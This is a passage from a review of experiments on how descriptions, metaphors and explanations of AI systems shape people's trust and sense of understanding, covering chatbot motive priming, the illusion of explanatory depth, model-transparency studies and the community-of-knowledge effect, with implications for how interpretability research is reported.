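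In each group, about half of the people used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model released before ChatGPT. The others used a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | No motive | Deceptive | Caring | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 0.0005 |
| GPT-3: empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 0.0004 |
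| GPT-3: would recommend | 3.89 | 3.83 | 4.83 | 0.016 |
| GPT-3: effective mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 0.019 |
| GPT-3: generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 | 0.13 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 | 0.78 |
| ELIZA: empathetic | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 | 0.16 |

Among GPT-3 users, describing the AI as caring raised most ratings. The warning about deception lowered trust but otherwise changed little compared with the description that gave the AI no motives. Only the results for trust and empathy would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the 12 questions of this kind. Some participants may also have repeated the description when they rated empathy. The same may be true of the video experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the companion video changed beliefs but not how often people followed a chatbot's answers.

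The descriptions had no detectable effect on ratings of ELIZA. Its users agreed strongly that it often said things that made no sense, and most of their ratings were near the bottom of the scale. Either a description cannot raise the ratings of a system that obviously fails, or the scale left too little room to show a difference.

According to MIT News, 88% of the people who read that the chatbot cared believed it, as did 79% of those who read that it had no motives, but only 44% of those who read the warning that it was manipulative. The paper's tables suggest that the last figure was lower. For the GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, every average is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which is what a group of 16 people would produce. Sixteen people would be less than a third of the roughly 50 GPT-3 users who read the warning.

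The differences were much larger when the researchers grouped people by the motive they perceived. Trust in the GPT-3 chatbot averaged 5.17 among those who thought it was caring and 2.38 among those who thought it was manipulative. But people were not randomly assigned to these groups, and someone who has a helpful conversation may conclude afterward that the chatbot cares. The crowdsourced metaphors have the same problem.

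It also weakens the study's best-known claim, that belief and behavior reinforce each other. Pat Pataranutaporn told MIT News that when people change their behavior toward the AI, the AI changes too. The charts of how positive the messages were also group people by the motive they perceived. Among GPT-3 users, messages on both sides became more negative in the manipulative group, which seems to have had only 16 members. In the caring group, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive by one of two measures (p = 0.039, against 0.06 on the other), but the users' messages did not. The evidence for a positive spiral is therefore weak.

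### Expectation, experience and the gap between them

In both experiments, a description sets people's expectations of an AI system, and using the system then confirms or violates them. Khadpe and colleagues set out two theories of how people judge a system that differs from what they expected. In assimilation theory, people see what they expected to see, so their judgment moves toward the expectation. In contrast theory, they notice the difference, so their judgment moves away from it.

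A simple formula covers both:

J = X + k(E − X)

Here E is the rating people expect to give, X is the rating they would give the experience without any description, and J is their final rating. If k is zero, the description has no lasting effect. A k between 0 and 1 means assimilation, and a negative k means contrast. When two groups have the same experience, X cancels out, and k is the difference between their final ratings divided by the difference between their expected ratings.

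For usability in the travel experiment, the high-competence group started 0.69 points higher and ended 0.44 points lower, so k is about −0.64, a strong contrast effect. For warmth, the group that expected more started 0.82 points higher and ended 0.14 points higher, so k is about 0.17, which is not reliably different from zero. For the chatbot experiment, k can't be calculated because the researchers did not publish ratings from before use. But the caring group ended with higher ratings, which is the direction of assimilation.

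The formula leaves out whether people welcome a surprise. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) applies expectancy violations theory, which considers both whether a person expected a behavior and whether they liked it. A chatbot that is chattier than expected can please one user and annoy another, even when the gap between expectation and experience is the same size. The theory may also help explain why warmth and competence have different effects, since hardly anyone minds a booking system that is more competent than they expected.

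*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied how chatbots behaved rather than how they were described. Its 115 participants talked to chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy, and both warmth and competence predicted trust and perceived usefulness. The travel experiment therefore gives designers a reason not to promise too much, but no reason to make a system less competent.

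### Tests on newer models

Neither the travel experiment nor the chatbot experiment used a current language model, and their participants had less experience with AI than people have now. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4, but they varied claims about capability rather than metaphors. Each of 162 Americans saw a page that named a model, gave it scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with related models. The page was accurate for a third of participants, named a better model than the one they used for another third (oversold), and named a worse one for the rest (undersold).

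Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79 (p < 0.001). Participants then used the model to describe an image so that an image generator could match it, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. Afterward, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them, but Morabito and colleagues report that the gap did not fully close. The remaining gap shows assimilation, which the design probably understates because the weakest models could not be undersold and the strongest could not be oversold. The oversold group therefore had worse models on average and still gave higher ratings.

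This result is the opposite of the one for competence in the travel experiment, possibly because the gap between the descriptions was smaller. The two descriptions differed by 0.25 points before use on a five-point scale of usefulness and ease of use, compared with 0.69 points for usability in the travel experiment. People may assimilate small gaps and react against large ones, such as the gap between a toddler and a professional. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment here varied both kinds of description on the same system.

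Morabito and colleagues found no sign that the page affected frequent chatbot users less than others, though a sample of 162 could easily miss such a difference. A difference is plausible because frequent users may know better what to expect. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, frequent ChatGPT users more often said that an answer met or exceeded their expectations.

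The descriptions also changed how people worked, mostly on the acronyms. Oversold users sent more and shorter messages and submitted text closer to the model's own wording, while undersold users collaborated more. The real model affected the quality of the results (p < 0.001), but the description had no detectable effect (p = 0.28). Based on the published figures, one step of overselling could still have improved quality almost as much as one step up in the real model. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.30). Noisy grades could also explain why the quality of people's results did not predict how their impressions changed.

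Whether people said the model had met their expectations did predict the change in their ratings, with a standardized coefficient of about 0.5. Morabito and colleagues treat this as evidence for the role of the gap. It is partly circular, since a person who says a model exceeded expectations has nearly said that their opinion of it went up. The random assignment is better evidence. Ratings rose more the further a description undersold the model.

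A field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. came closer to testing a metaphor in the workplace. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, randomly assigned 388 employees, in pairs, to one of two training programs for Microsoft's assistant Copilot. One taught the basic functions. The other presented AI as a "thought partner" and a "smart intern" and included practice in refining prompts over several turns. The best documents from employees in the second program were better than the best from the first, and the second group's beliefs about AI became more positive.

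The experiment doesn't show that the metaphors caused either result, because the partner group also had extra practice and worked in the afternoon, while the other group worked in the morning. Before the training, the partner group had to follow a strict procedure for writing with a colleague, and 77 of its members could not connect with their partners. Farach and colleagues think the improvement in beliefs was probably a recovery from that bad start. The analysis of individual documents covers only 210 of the 388 employees, and the two groups differed in how many documents they produced.

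## Explanations of AI predictions and how well people think they understand them

In the video study by Chen and colleagues, people who watched a few minutes on next-word prediction became more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted, but the researchers did not test whether they could. Since 2002, psychologists have measured the gap between how well people think they understand a mechanism and how well they can explain it, starting with objects such as zippers and can openers. Computer scientists later looked for the same gap in people who received explanations of an AI system's predictions. Most of their experiments predate ChatGPT and used models far simpler than a language model. They are still closer to "looking inside" than the experiments on wording, because participants saw something of how the system reached its answers.

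### Rating, explaining and rating again

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper. For four of these, they wrote an explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

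People rated their understanding higher before writing the explanations than after. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta), so a general tendency to overrate oneself doesn't explain it. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion for devices again in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

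One objection is that people may answer a different question the second time they rate their understanding. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, "How does this work?" can be a question about parts or about use. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, argue that people first rate how well they understand what a device does and then, after writing an explanation, how well they understand its mechanism. The rating would then drop even if nobody had been overconfident about the mechanism.

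*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence against this. In two of its three experiments, the instructions for both ratings defined understanding as the ability to describe every step and how each causes the next, and ratings still fell. But the ambiguity remains a problem for surveys about AI, where "I understand how ChatGPT works" may only mean "I know how to use it".

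### Four causes, and the labeled diagram

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes of the illusion of explanatory depth. The most relevant to interpretability research is that people confuse knowing the names of a system's parts with knowing how the system works. The parts of most complex systems are made of smaller parts. People who can name and describe the top level often assume they understand the whole, although they know little about the levels below.

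A reader could make this mistake with an attribution graph, the diagram Lindsey and colleagues use to show which features contributed to a model's answer. In their best-known example, "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and "Texas" to "Austin", and the reader can soon name the parts and repeat their order. But the labels are the researchers' summaries of groups of features, and each arrow stands for a calculation that the diagram doesn't show. Someone who saw the same network as a table of numbers would hardly feel that they understood it. This is only a prediction from the theory, because the experiments below used tables and formulas instead of such diagrams.

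People also overestimate how well they remember what they have seen, and their mental image may not match the original. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion of understanding most robust for things with visible mechanisms, which people can explain on the spot by looking at them. If this carries over to AI, a metaphor that suggests people can see inside the system could produce more false confidence than one that doesn't. Lawson (2006) found that people made fewer errors about bicycles when they had a real one in front of them, but they still made some, as did bicycle experts.

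The third cause is that explanations have no clear end point. People know at once whether they can name the capital of France, but they find it hard to say what a complete explanation of a car engine would contain. Even researchers could hardly say what a complete explanation of a language model would contain. The fourth cause is lack of practice. People recall facts and follow procedures every day but rarely have to explain a mechanism, so they seldom find out that they can't explain one.

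### Loan predictions in red and blue

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether people also overestimate how much they learn from explanations of AI predictions. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform, where a model estimated each applicant's risk of default from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependents. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees, too many for a person to follow at once.

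The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the facts that went into it:

predicted risk = average risk + contribution of fact 1 + … + contribution of fact 7

The average risk was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points, so the software shaded that cell of the table blue. It shaded facts that raised the risk red and used stronger colors for larger contributions. The contributions always add up to the prediction, but the same fact can count for more or less depending on the applicant's other facts. Each explanation covers only one applicant, so participants had to work out how the model behaved in general from many cases.

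Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 1 meant they could name the facts the model used and what it predicted, a 4 meant they understood which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they knew how much each value contributed and how the facts interacted. The researchers ran the study online with 107 paid participants and in moderated video calls with 40 people from a university mailing list. The table shows average ratings at each stage.

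| Stage | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes with the predictions alone | 4.33 | Not included |
| After exploring the shaded table | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing the test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The shaded table raised the online ratings by 0.42 (p < 0.01). Everyone had first seen the predictions without explanations, so part of the increase may come from the extra time with the data.

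The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges contained the model's prediction for an applicant, and in two, they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers. The online participants averaged 2.66 and the supervised ones 2.85, so both groups did better than chance but got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. Every participant saw the explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show whether the explanations improved measured understanding.

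Chromik and colleagues conclude that non-experts are subject to the illusion of explanatory depth when they use such explanations. The term fits the online group poorly, because in the original account people discover the gaps in their knowledge while they try to explain. The online ratings did not change significantly after the writing or the test, and they fell by about a point only when participants saw which answers they had got wrong. Lowering a self-rating after seeing one's mistakes is ordinary learning from feedback, though it does suggest that the earlier ratings were too high. The final average was lower than the one from before any explanation, but the researchers did not test that difference.

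In the supervised group, ratings fell by 0.65 after the writing task, as the theory predicts. Chromik and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to effort, since supervised participants spent 10.9 minutes writing and online participants 6.7. But the groups also came from different populations, and the supervised group gave its first rating only after exploring the shaded table. Meyers and colleagues point out that people tend to rate themselves higher the first time they answer a question than when they answer it again, even if nothing has happened in between. The supervised group's drop came at its second rating. The online group had already rated itself twice by then, and its next two ratings hardly moved. Measuring how much of the drop came from repetition would require a group that rated itself twice without writing anything.

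Six supervised participants thought aloud, which showed how they came to overestimate their understanding. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other facts, but found an exception after looking at more applicants. Some remembered only part of an explanation, such as a high risk for self-employed people in rural areas, and missed that another fact, such as gender, had also affected the prediction. They struggled to judge how far they could generalize from a single case.

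Each attribution graph also explains a single case, the model's response to one prompt. Participants in the loan study saw 16 applicants at once and could call up more or invent their own. A newspaper reader usually sees one or two examples, and the examples in the paper by Lindsey and colleagues came from the minority of prompts on which the method worked well.

### A visible model and a black box

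Because someone may feel that they understand a model and still use it badly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured what people did with a model whose workings they could see. In four preregistered experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in one New York neighborhood with a model's help.

The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact about an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. The simpler version used two facts, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the other version used eight. Some participants saw these fixed numbers (the visible model), and others saw only the prediction (the black box). For nearly all the apartments, every group received the same prediction, so differences in behavior came from how the researchers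 presented the model. People in the visible-model groups saw the complete and exact calculation, unlike readers of an attribution graph.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The others practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

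People who saw the two-fact model's formula guessed its predictions more accurately than the other groups did (p < 0.001), so showing the formula improved measured understanding, but only for this simpler model. People who saw all eight numbers guessed worst, in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Their own price estimates also had the largest errors.

Participants didn't follow the visible two-fact model more closely than the eight-fact black box (p = 0.50). The researchers had recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. On ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were more accurate than participants' own estimates, so following them would have helped. People who saw the two-fact formula said they were more confident in its predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they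 didn't follow them more closely. In the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new people and prices closer to the American median, the gap in confidence was smaller and no longer significant.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people first estimated every price without help and could revise their estimates after they saw the model's. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

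weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

The weight is 1 for someone who adopts the prediction, 0 for someone who ignores it, and 0.5 for someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million. The visible two-fact model and the eight-fact black box again did not differ significantly (p = 0.21). Labeling the black-box predictions "Human Expert" instead of "Model" for one group also made no detectable difference. This resembles the null result for reliance in the video study by Chen and colleagues.

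Seeing the model's formula also did not help people catch errors. The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula had the information to notice this, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who were shown a black-box model (p = 0.003).

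| Experiment | What was different | Effect of a visible model on correcting the one-bedroom, three-bathroom price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,250 people) | New York prices | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 (750 people) | Prices one-tenth as high | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 (1,000 people) | Own estimates first | No detectable difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 (800 people), no warning | No guessing of the model's prediction | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
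| 4, with a warning | Message that the apartment was unusual | No detectable difference (p = 0.996) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers overwhelmed people, so they overlooked how odd the apartment was. They also considered anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward an earlier figure. Participants in the first two experiments had guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who saw the simple formula could guess the inflated price quite well. The fourth experiment left out this guess, but the gap remained, so anchoring on the guess can't be the only cause.

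Information overload is an odd explanation for the fourth experiment, which used only the two-fact model. The formula may instead have made the price look justified, since anyone could check that three bathrooms account for $1,050,000 of it. The warning to consider the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms would have helped both people who had overlooked it and people who had accepted the formula's treatment of it, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

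The researchers say the effect disappears with the warning. Their evidence is good for the apartment in the table but weaker for another with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. The visible model's effect on that one was significant without the warning (p < 0.001) but not with it (p = 0.10), though the difference between those results need not itself be significant. If the two comparisons were about equally precise, the change in the effect had a p-value of roughly 0.19, compared with about 0.01 for the apartment in the table.

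The participants were laypeople, and the researchers warn that other tasks, models or users could give different results. People who saw the two-fact model also had more information than it used, which may have made it look crude. Still, the experiments distinguish outcomes that the word "transparency" combines. The visible formula made the model easier to predict, did not detectably change how closely people followed it, and in three of four experiments made a large error harder to correct. The argument that an "MRI for AI" would help people oversee AI systems depends on people being able to correct errors, the outcome for which the evidence is least encouraging.

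### Specialists and their charts

The results for laypeople may not apply to specialists, but even professionals can accept explanations uncritically. Chromik and colleagues summarize a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from interpretability tools at face value and did not use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. The charts seem to have encouraged quick intuitive judgments instead of analysis. Chromik and colleagues also mention a 2018 evaluation by Dennis Collaris and colleagues, whose users did not question explanations of individual predictions even when the researchers tried to provoke them into doing so.

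These studies are several years old, and the tools they examined explain predictions made from tables of data, not the inner workings of language models. They matter here because journalists and lawmakers usually see an interpretability result after a specialist has interpreted it. If the specialist has taken a chart at face value, the mistake will carry over into public accounts, and readers without the data can't notice it.

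### Explanations from a chatbot

People now often get explanations from AI systems. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint, reports an experiment in which 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. One group first put the questions to a customized version of ChatGPT, which returned texts the researchers had checked. Another group received the same texts directly, and a control group received nothing. The students then wrote their explanations and rated them.

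The drop from the prediction to the later self-rating was largest among the students who had used the chatbot. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of students who had read the same texts directly, according to human coders and software that measured length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning. Since the texts were identical, the difference must come from how the students received them. Asking a question and getting an answer may feel more like knowing than reading a handout does, or the students may have read the chatbot's answers less carefully.

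A large drop can come from a high prediction or from a low rating afterward. The chatbot group wrote worse explanations, so its members had reason to rate them lower. The size of the drop alone therefore can't show that the chatbot made students more confident at the start. The experiment was also small, with about 34 students per group. It could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the true effects may be smaller than the ones it found.

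The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* offers a reason to expect such an effect. People may believe they know what they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. They may also assume that a shallow explanation is deep because it came from an authoritative source. The essay does not test these claims, but the point about authoritative sources applies equally to a press release that reports what a "microscope" found in a model.

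### What lowers the ratings

Researchers commonly ask people to write an explanation of a subject to reduce how much they overestimate their knowledge of it. They usually assume that this works because people notice gaps in what they know. Wilson and Marsh, in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, investigate whether the effect comes from how complete people find the explanation they have just written.

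Meyers and colleagues tested whether explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things. In their first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them and then rated all six again. Ratings for the thing they had explained fell by about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes. Ratings for other things also fell. For example, after trying to explain how a zipper works, people gave lower ratings than before to their understanding of how snow forms.

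The second and third experiments, with 327 and 264 people, added a control group that read about a bedroom instead of writing an explanation, so repetition alone can't account for the results. Dropout seems to have been uneven between the conditions, which could have left more reflective participants in the group that wrote explanations. The researchers reply that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, where dropout was more uneven, which is the opposite of what one would expect if dropout were the cause.

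*Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* also found that people's ratings of their own understanding fell even more for devices they had not explained than for those they had. The quality of their explanations did not affect this drop. A week later, the illusion had at least partly returned, both for the devices they had explained and for new ones.

If failing to explain a zipper makes people doubt what they know about snow, they have become more modest in general, not discovered a gap in their knowledge of snow. This is an improvement for people who were overconfident, but it could make someone who does understand a subject underrate themselves. If a researcher asks readers to explain how a microscope for AI works, and they then rate their own understanding lower, the researcher can't conclude that they now know which faults the method would miss. Only a test of their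 understanding could show that.

The remedy also takes effort. In the loan study, writing lowered supervised participants' ratings of their own understanding but hardly affected the ratings of people working alone online, who needed to see their test results. Most participants in both groups (85% of supervised and 69% of online participants) agreed that the procedure had helped them judge how well they understood. Someone reading an article about AI would do no such writing and see no test results unless the publisher added a quiz.

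In the apartment experiments, a specific warning improved people's decisions without requiring them to explain anything. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see the model's, because in the experiment that used this order, showing people the model's internals did no detectable harm. That experiment also differed from the others in other ways, including a shorter practice phase, so the benefit is uncertain. In interpretability research, the equivalent warning would be a sentence beside the diagram about what it leaves out.

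Explaining can also affect political opinions. In a study by Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman, whose abstract Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, asking people to explain in detail how policies work lowered their ratings of their own understanding and made their attitudes more moderate. Asking people to list the reasons for their preferences had neither effect. This matters for surveys on AI rules, since people asked why they support compulsory scans of AI models need only give reasons, while people asked how a scan would detect a lying model have to explain a mechanism.

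People who become less sure of their own understanding may also rely more on other people's. In earlier work that Meyers and colleagues describe, people tried and failed to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy. They then revised their opinions more when they learned what economists thought than when they learned what the public thought. The same happened after they tried to explain how a helicopter takes off. Asking people to explain how researchers look inside a model might therefore make them defer to the researchers instead of questioning the metaphor.

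## Being told that an explanation exists or that experts understand

In the loan and apartment experiments, participants saw at least part of how a model reached its predictions. Most people who hear that researchers can look inside AI learn only that an explanation exists, or that some experts have one. Several research teams have tested the effect of hearing only this, and it seems to make people feel that they understand slightly more, although they have learned nothing about the mechanism. Experiments on judges, recruiters and doctors also help explain why people demand more explanation from an algorithm than from a person.

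### The prospect of an explanation

Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who believe they can get an explanation of an algorithm feel that they understand it better, even if they never read the explanation. For example, a lender might put a link labeled "How we decided" beside a loan decision. Applicants who saw the link but didn't open it would still feel better informed. This feeling can lead people to rely on the algorithm's recommendations. That reliance is unfounded even when the algorithm is accurate, because they have learned nothing that justifies it.

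The researchers attribute the effect to a feeling of empowerment. Knowing they can get an explanation makes people feel more in control, which encourages the sense that they already understand. Rozenblit and Keil's four causes of the illusion of explanatory depth mostly concern people who have seen the object or know the names of its parts, whereas here the prospect of an explanation is enough.

The effect depended on the target of the explanation and on how much people thought it would help them use the algorithm more effectively. The dependence on usefulness fits the empowerment account, since an explanation people can't use gives them little power. It also suggests that a news story about interpretability would have a weaker effect than the lender's link. Someone who reads about an attribution graph can't use it to get better answers from a chatbot, and will probably never open the paper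 that contains it.

But people may see usefulness where there is little. The machine video by Chen and colleagues raised viewers' confidence in using language models, though it gave no advice on how to use them.

### Understanding borrowed from scientists

Newspaper readers are more like the participants in an earlier set of experiments, in which someone else had the explanation. Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, gave people short reports of invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows without a light source. The reports described each phenomenon without explaining it, and stated either that scientists understood it or that they did not yet understand it. People then rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings for three of the four experiments, as given in Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us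 feel that we do* (2016).

| Experiment | People | Scientists understand | Scientists understand, but it is secret | Scientists don't understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 2.42 | Not included | 1.79 |
| 2 | 106 | 1.93 | 1.77 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 257 | 2.10 | Not included | 1.90 |

All the averages were low, so few people believed they really understood the glowing rock. The effect was a small upward shift near the bottom of the scale. It was largest in the smallest experiment and only a third as large in the fourth, which had almost four times as many people. The researchers had changed the texts in between, which may explain the difference, but small studies also tend to exaggerate effects, as in the crime experiments.

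Sloman and Rabb explain the shift with what they call the community of knowledge. Nobody can know everything, so people rely on others for most of the knowledge they need, and they don't distinguish sharply between what they know and what others know. People make other mistakes about where their knowledge comes from, such as crediting themselves with what they got from a teammate or an algorithm. Eliseev (2023) distinguishes these mistakes from the community of knowledge, where the source is a larger group that shares its knowledge with the individual.

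If that is right, people should borrow less understanding from scientists who can't share what they know. To test this, some reports in the second experiment added that the explanation was a government secret. Sloman and Rabb conclude that the effect does not occur when the explanation is secret. The averages support a weaker conclusion, because the rating for secret explanations was about halfway between the other two. With only 106 people, the experiment could hardly distinguish half of a small effect from none.

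Still, this result, like that of Ostinelli and colleagues, suggests that access matters. Anthropic published its papers on Claude 3.5 Haiku and later released its tools for making attribution graphs, so a reader could in principle look up the explanation. A company that announced it had scanned its models but kept the results confidential would be closer to the secret condition. Its announcement should give readers a weaker feeling of understanding, even if its scans were better.

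The third experiment, with 244 people, tested two other explanations. People might claim to understand a phenomenon because they feel embarrassed not to when others do. Or they might be rating how understandable it is instead of how well they understand it. The researchers told some participants that phenomena of this kind were easy to understand and others that they were hard. Both explanations predict that this would change how much ratings rose when people heard that scientists understood the phenomenon, but ratings rose just as much in both cases.

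In the fourth experiment, the researchers shortened the descriptions and reminded readers that a description is not an explanation, but the effect persisted. In the apartment experiments, a warning about one unusual apartment largely removed the harm from showing the formula. A general disclaimer at the end of an article may therefore do less than a specific statement of what the method can't detect, though the two kinds of experiment are too different to compare directly.

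### Replications in other settings

Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, repeated the basic experiment with 291 Americans, asking about humming stalactites and a desert stone that melts in water. They call it the first attempted replication, although a Chinese one had appeared five years earlier. Participants again gave higher ratings of understanding when told that scientists understood the phenomenon (3.11 against 2.70 on a five-point scale, p < 0.001). The researchers reversed each person's second set of answers before combining them with the first, so these averages are not ordinary ratings, but the direction of the effect is clear.

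Half of the reports cited a local newspaper and half an academic journal, but the source made no detectable difference to people's sense of understanding (p = 0.56). If the same is true for AI, a claim that researchers understand a model could have as much effect in a short news item as in a scientific publication.

Jones and Haga also asked participants to rate whether they had received an explanation. Ratings were higher when the report stated that scientists understood the phenomenon (3.21 against 2.54), the largest difference in the study. The researchers reason that people who mistook the description for an explanation would have done so in both versions, so the difference must come from the community of knowledge. But stating that scientists have thoroughly explained something could itself make a report seem more explanatory. In that case, participants misjudged the text rather than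 drawing on the community of knowledge. This would be at least as worrying for journalism, since readers could finish an article believing that it had explained how a network works.

In a second study, 396 people judged a mock court hearing that included scientific testimony from an expert. The effect extended to the expert, whom participants found more credible, and to the testimony, which they gave more weight. Perceived similarity to the expert accounted for part of this. The finding is relevant to interpretability research, which is supposed to provide evidence about whether a model is safe. But jurors can see and hear the expert, while readers of a news story usually get a few quotations from a researcher at a company with an interest in the result.

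*How others drive our sense of understanding of policies* (Rabb, Han and Sloman, 2020) found the same effect for public policies as for invented rocks, in five experiments with 1,767 people. The effect did not depend on political party, and it persisted after changes to the experiment that the researchers had expected to remove it. People's attitudes were related to their sense of understanding but not to their actual knowledge.

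### Does knowledge raise the feeling, or does ignorance lower it?

Being told that scientists understand something may make people feel that they understand it more, or being told that scientists don't understand it may make them feel that they understand it less. To separate these effects, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan (2020), in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, added a third version of each report that didn't mention whether experts understood. They tested Chinese students on three invented scientific phenomena and three economic ones, and each student read two reports in each version.

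The students rated their understanding at 2.88 when told that experts understood, 2.78 when given no information about experts' understanding, and 2.60 when told that experts did not understand. The researchers had predicted that the last two ratings would be equal. Being told that experts did not understand lowered ratings significantly compared with no information (p < 0.05), and this drop made up almost two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest ratings. Being told that experts understood had no significant effect (p = 0.22).

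The evidence for this split is limited. The researchers did not test whether the fall of 0.18 was larger than the rise of 0.10, and the gap between them is small. The students answered faster than expected, which suggests that they paid little attention, and only 213 of the 322 remained in the main analysis. The results for scientific phenomena also look fragile, since only the glowing rock shows the expected effect (3.30 against 2.59). Warm ice shows none, and helium rain shows a slight effect in the opposite direction. The published average for scientific phenomena that experts don't understand is 2.49, which is lower than the average for any of the three items, so either it is an error or the figures come from different sets of students.

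Many accounts of AI include the claim that nobody fully understands how language models work, as in the "scientists don't understand" condition. If the split is real, a "seeing inside" metaphor such as a microscope would mostly restore the feeling of understanding that those accounts had lowered, and it might have little effect compared with reading nothing. A researcher who compared only a microscope story with a black-box story would find a difference and could easily attribute all of it to the microscope story.

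The reports in the experiments with invented phenomena described experts who understood a phenomenon fully or not at all, whereas Lindsey and colleagues claim only a partial understanding of some computations in one model. The experiments don't show whether partial expert understanding raises readers' own feeling of understanding less than full understanding does. The phenomena were also new to every participant, but readers of a story about AI often use the technology themselves, and many may assume that the engineers who built it know how it works. News that researchers have begun to look inside could show those readers how little the engineers had understood, and so lower their feeling of understanding instead of raising it.

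### Judges, recruiters and radiologists

People call AI a black box, though a judge's reasoning is also hidden from them. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether people overestimate their understanding of human decisions more than their understanding of algorithmic ones. In three experiments with about 400 people each, participants read about a decision made by either a person or an algorithm. Half rated their understanding of the process before trying to explain it in detail, and the other half rated it afterward.

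| Decision | Person, before explaining | Algorithm, before explaining | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Which applicants pass a video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Whether an MRI scan shows osteoarthritis | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who had not yet tried to explain the process claimed to understand the person much better than the algorithm. Explaining lowered both ratings, but the person's more, so the two ended up fairly close except in recruiting. The instructions asked people to write "GAP" wherever they couldn't explain something, which probably lowered the ratings further by itself. The researchers also didn't test how much participants actually knew. Some of the advantage for judges may be real, since most people can name something a judge would consider,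 such as earlier convictions.

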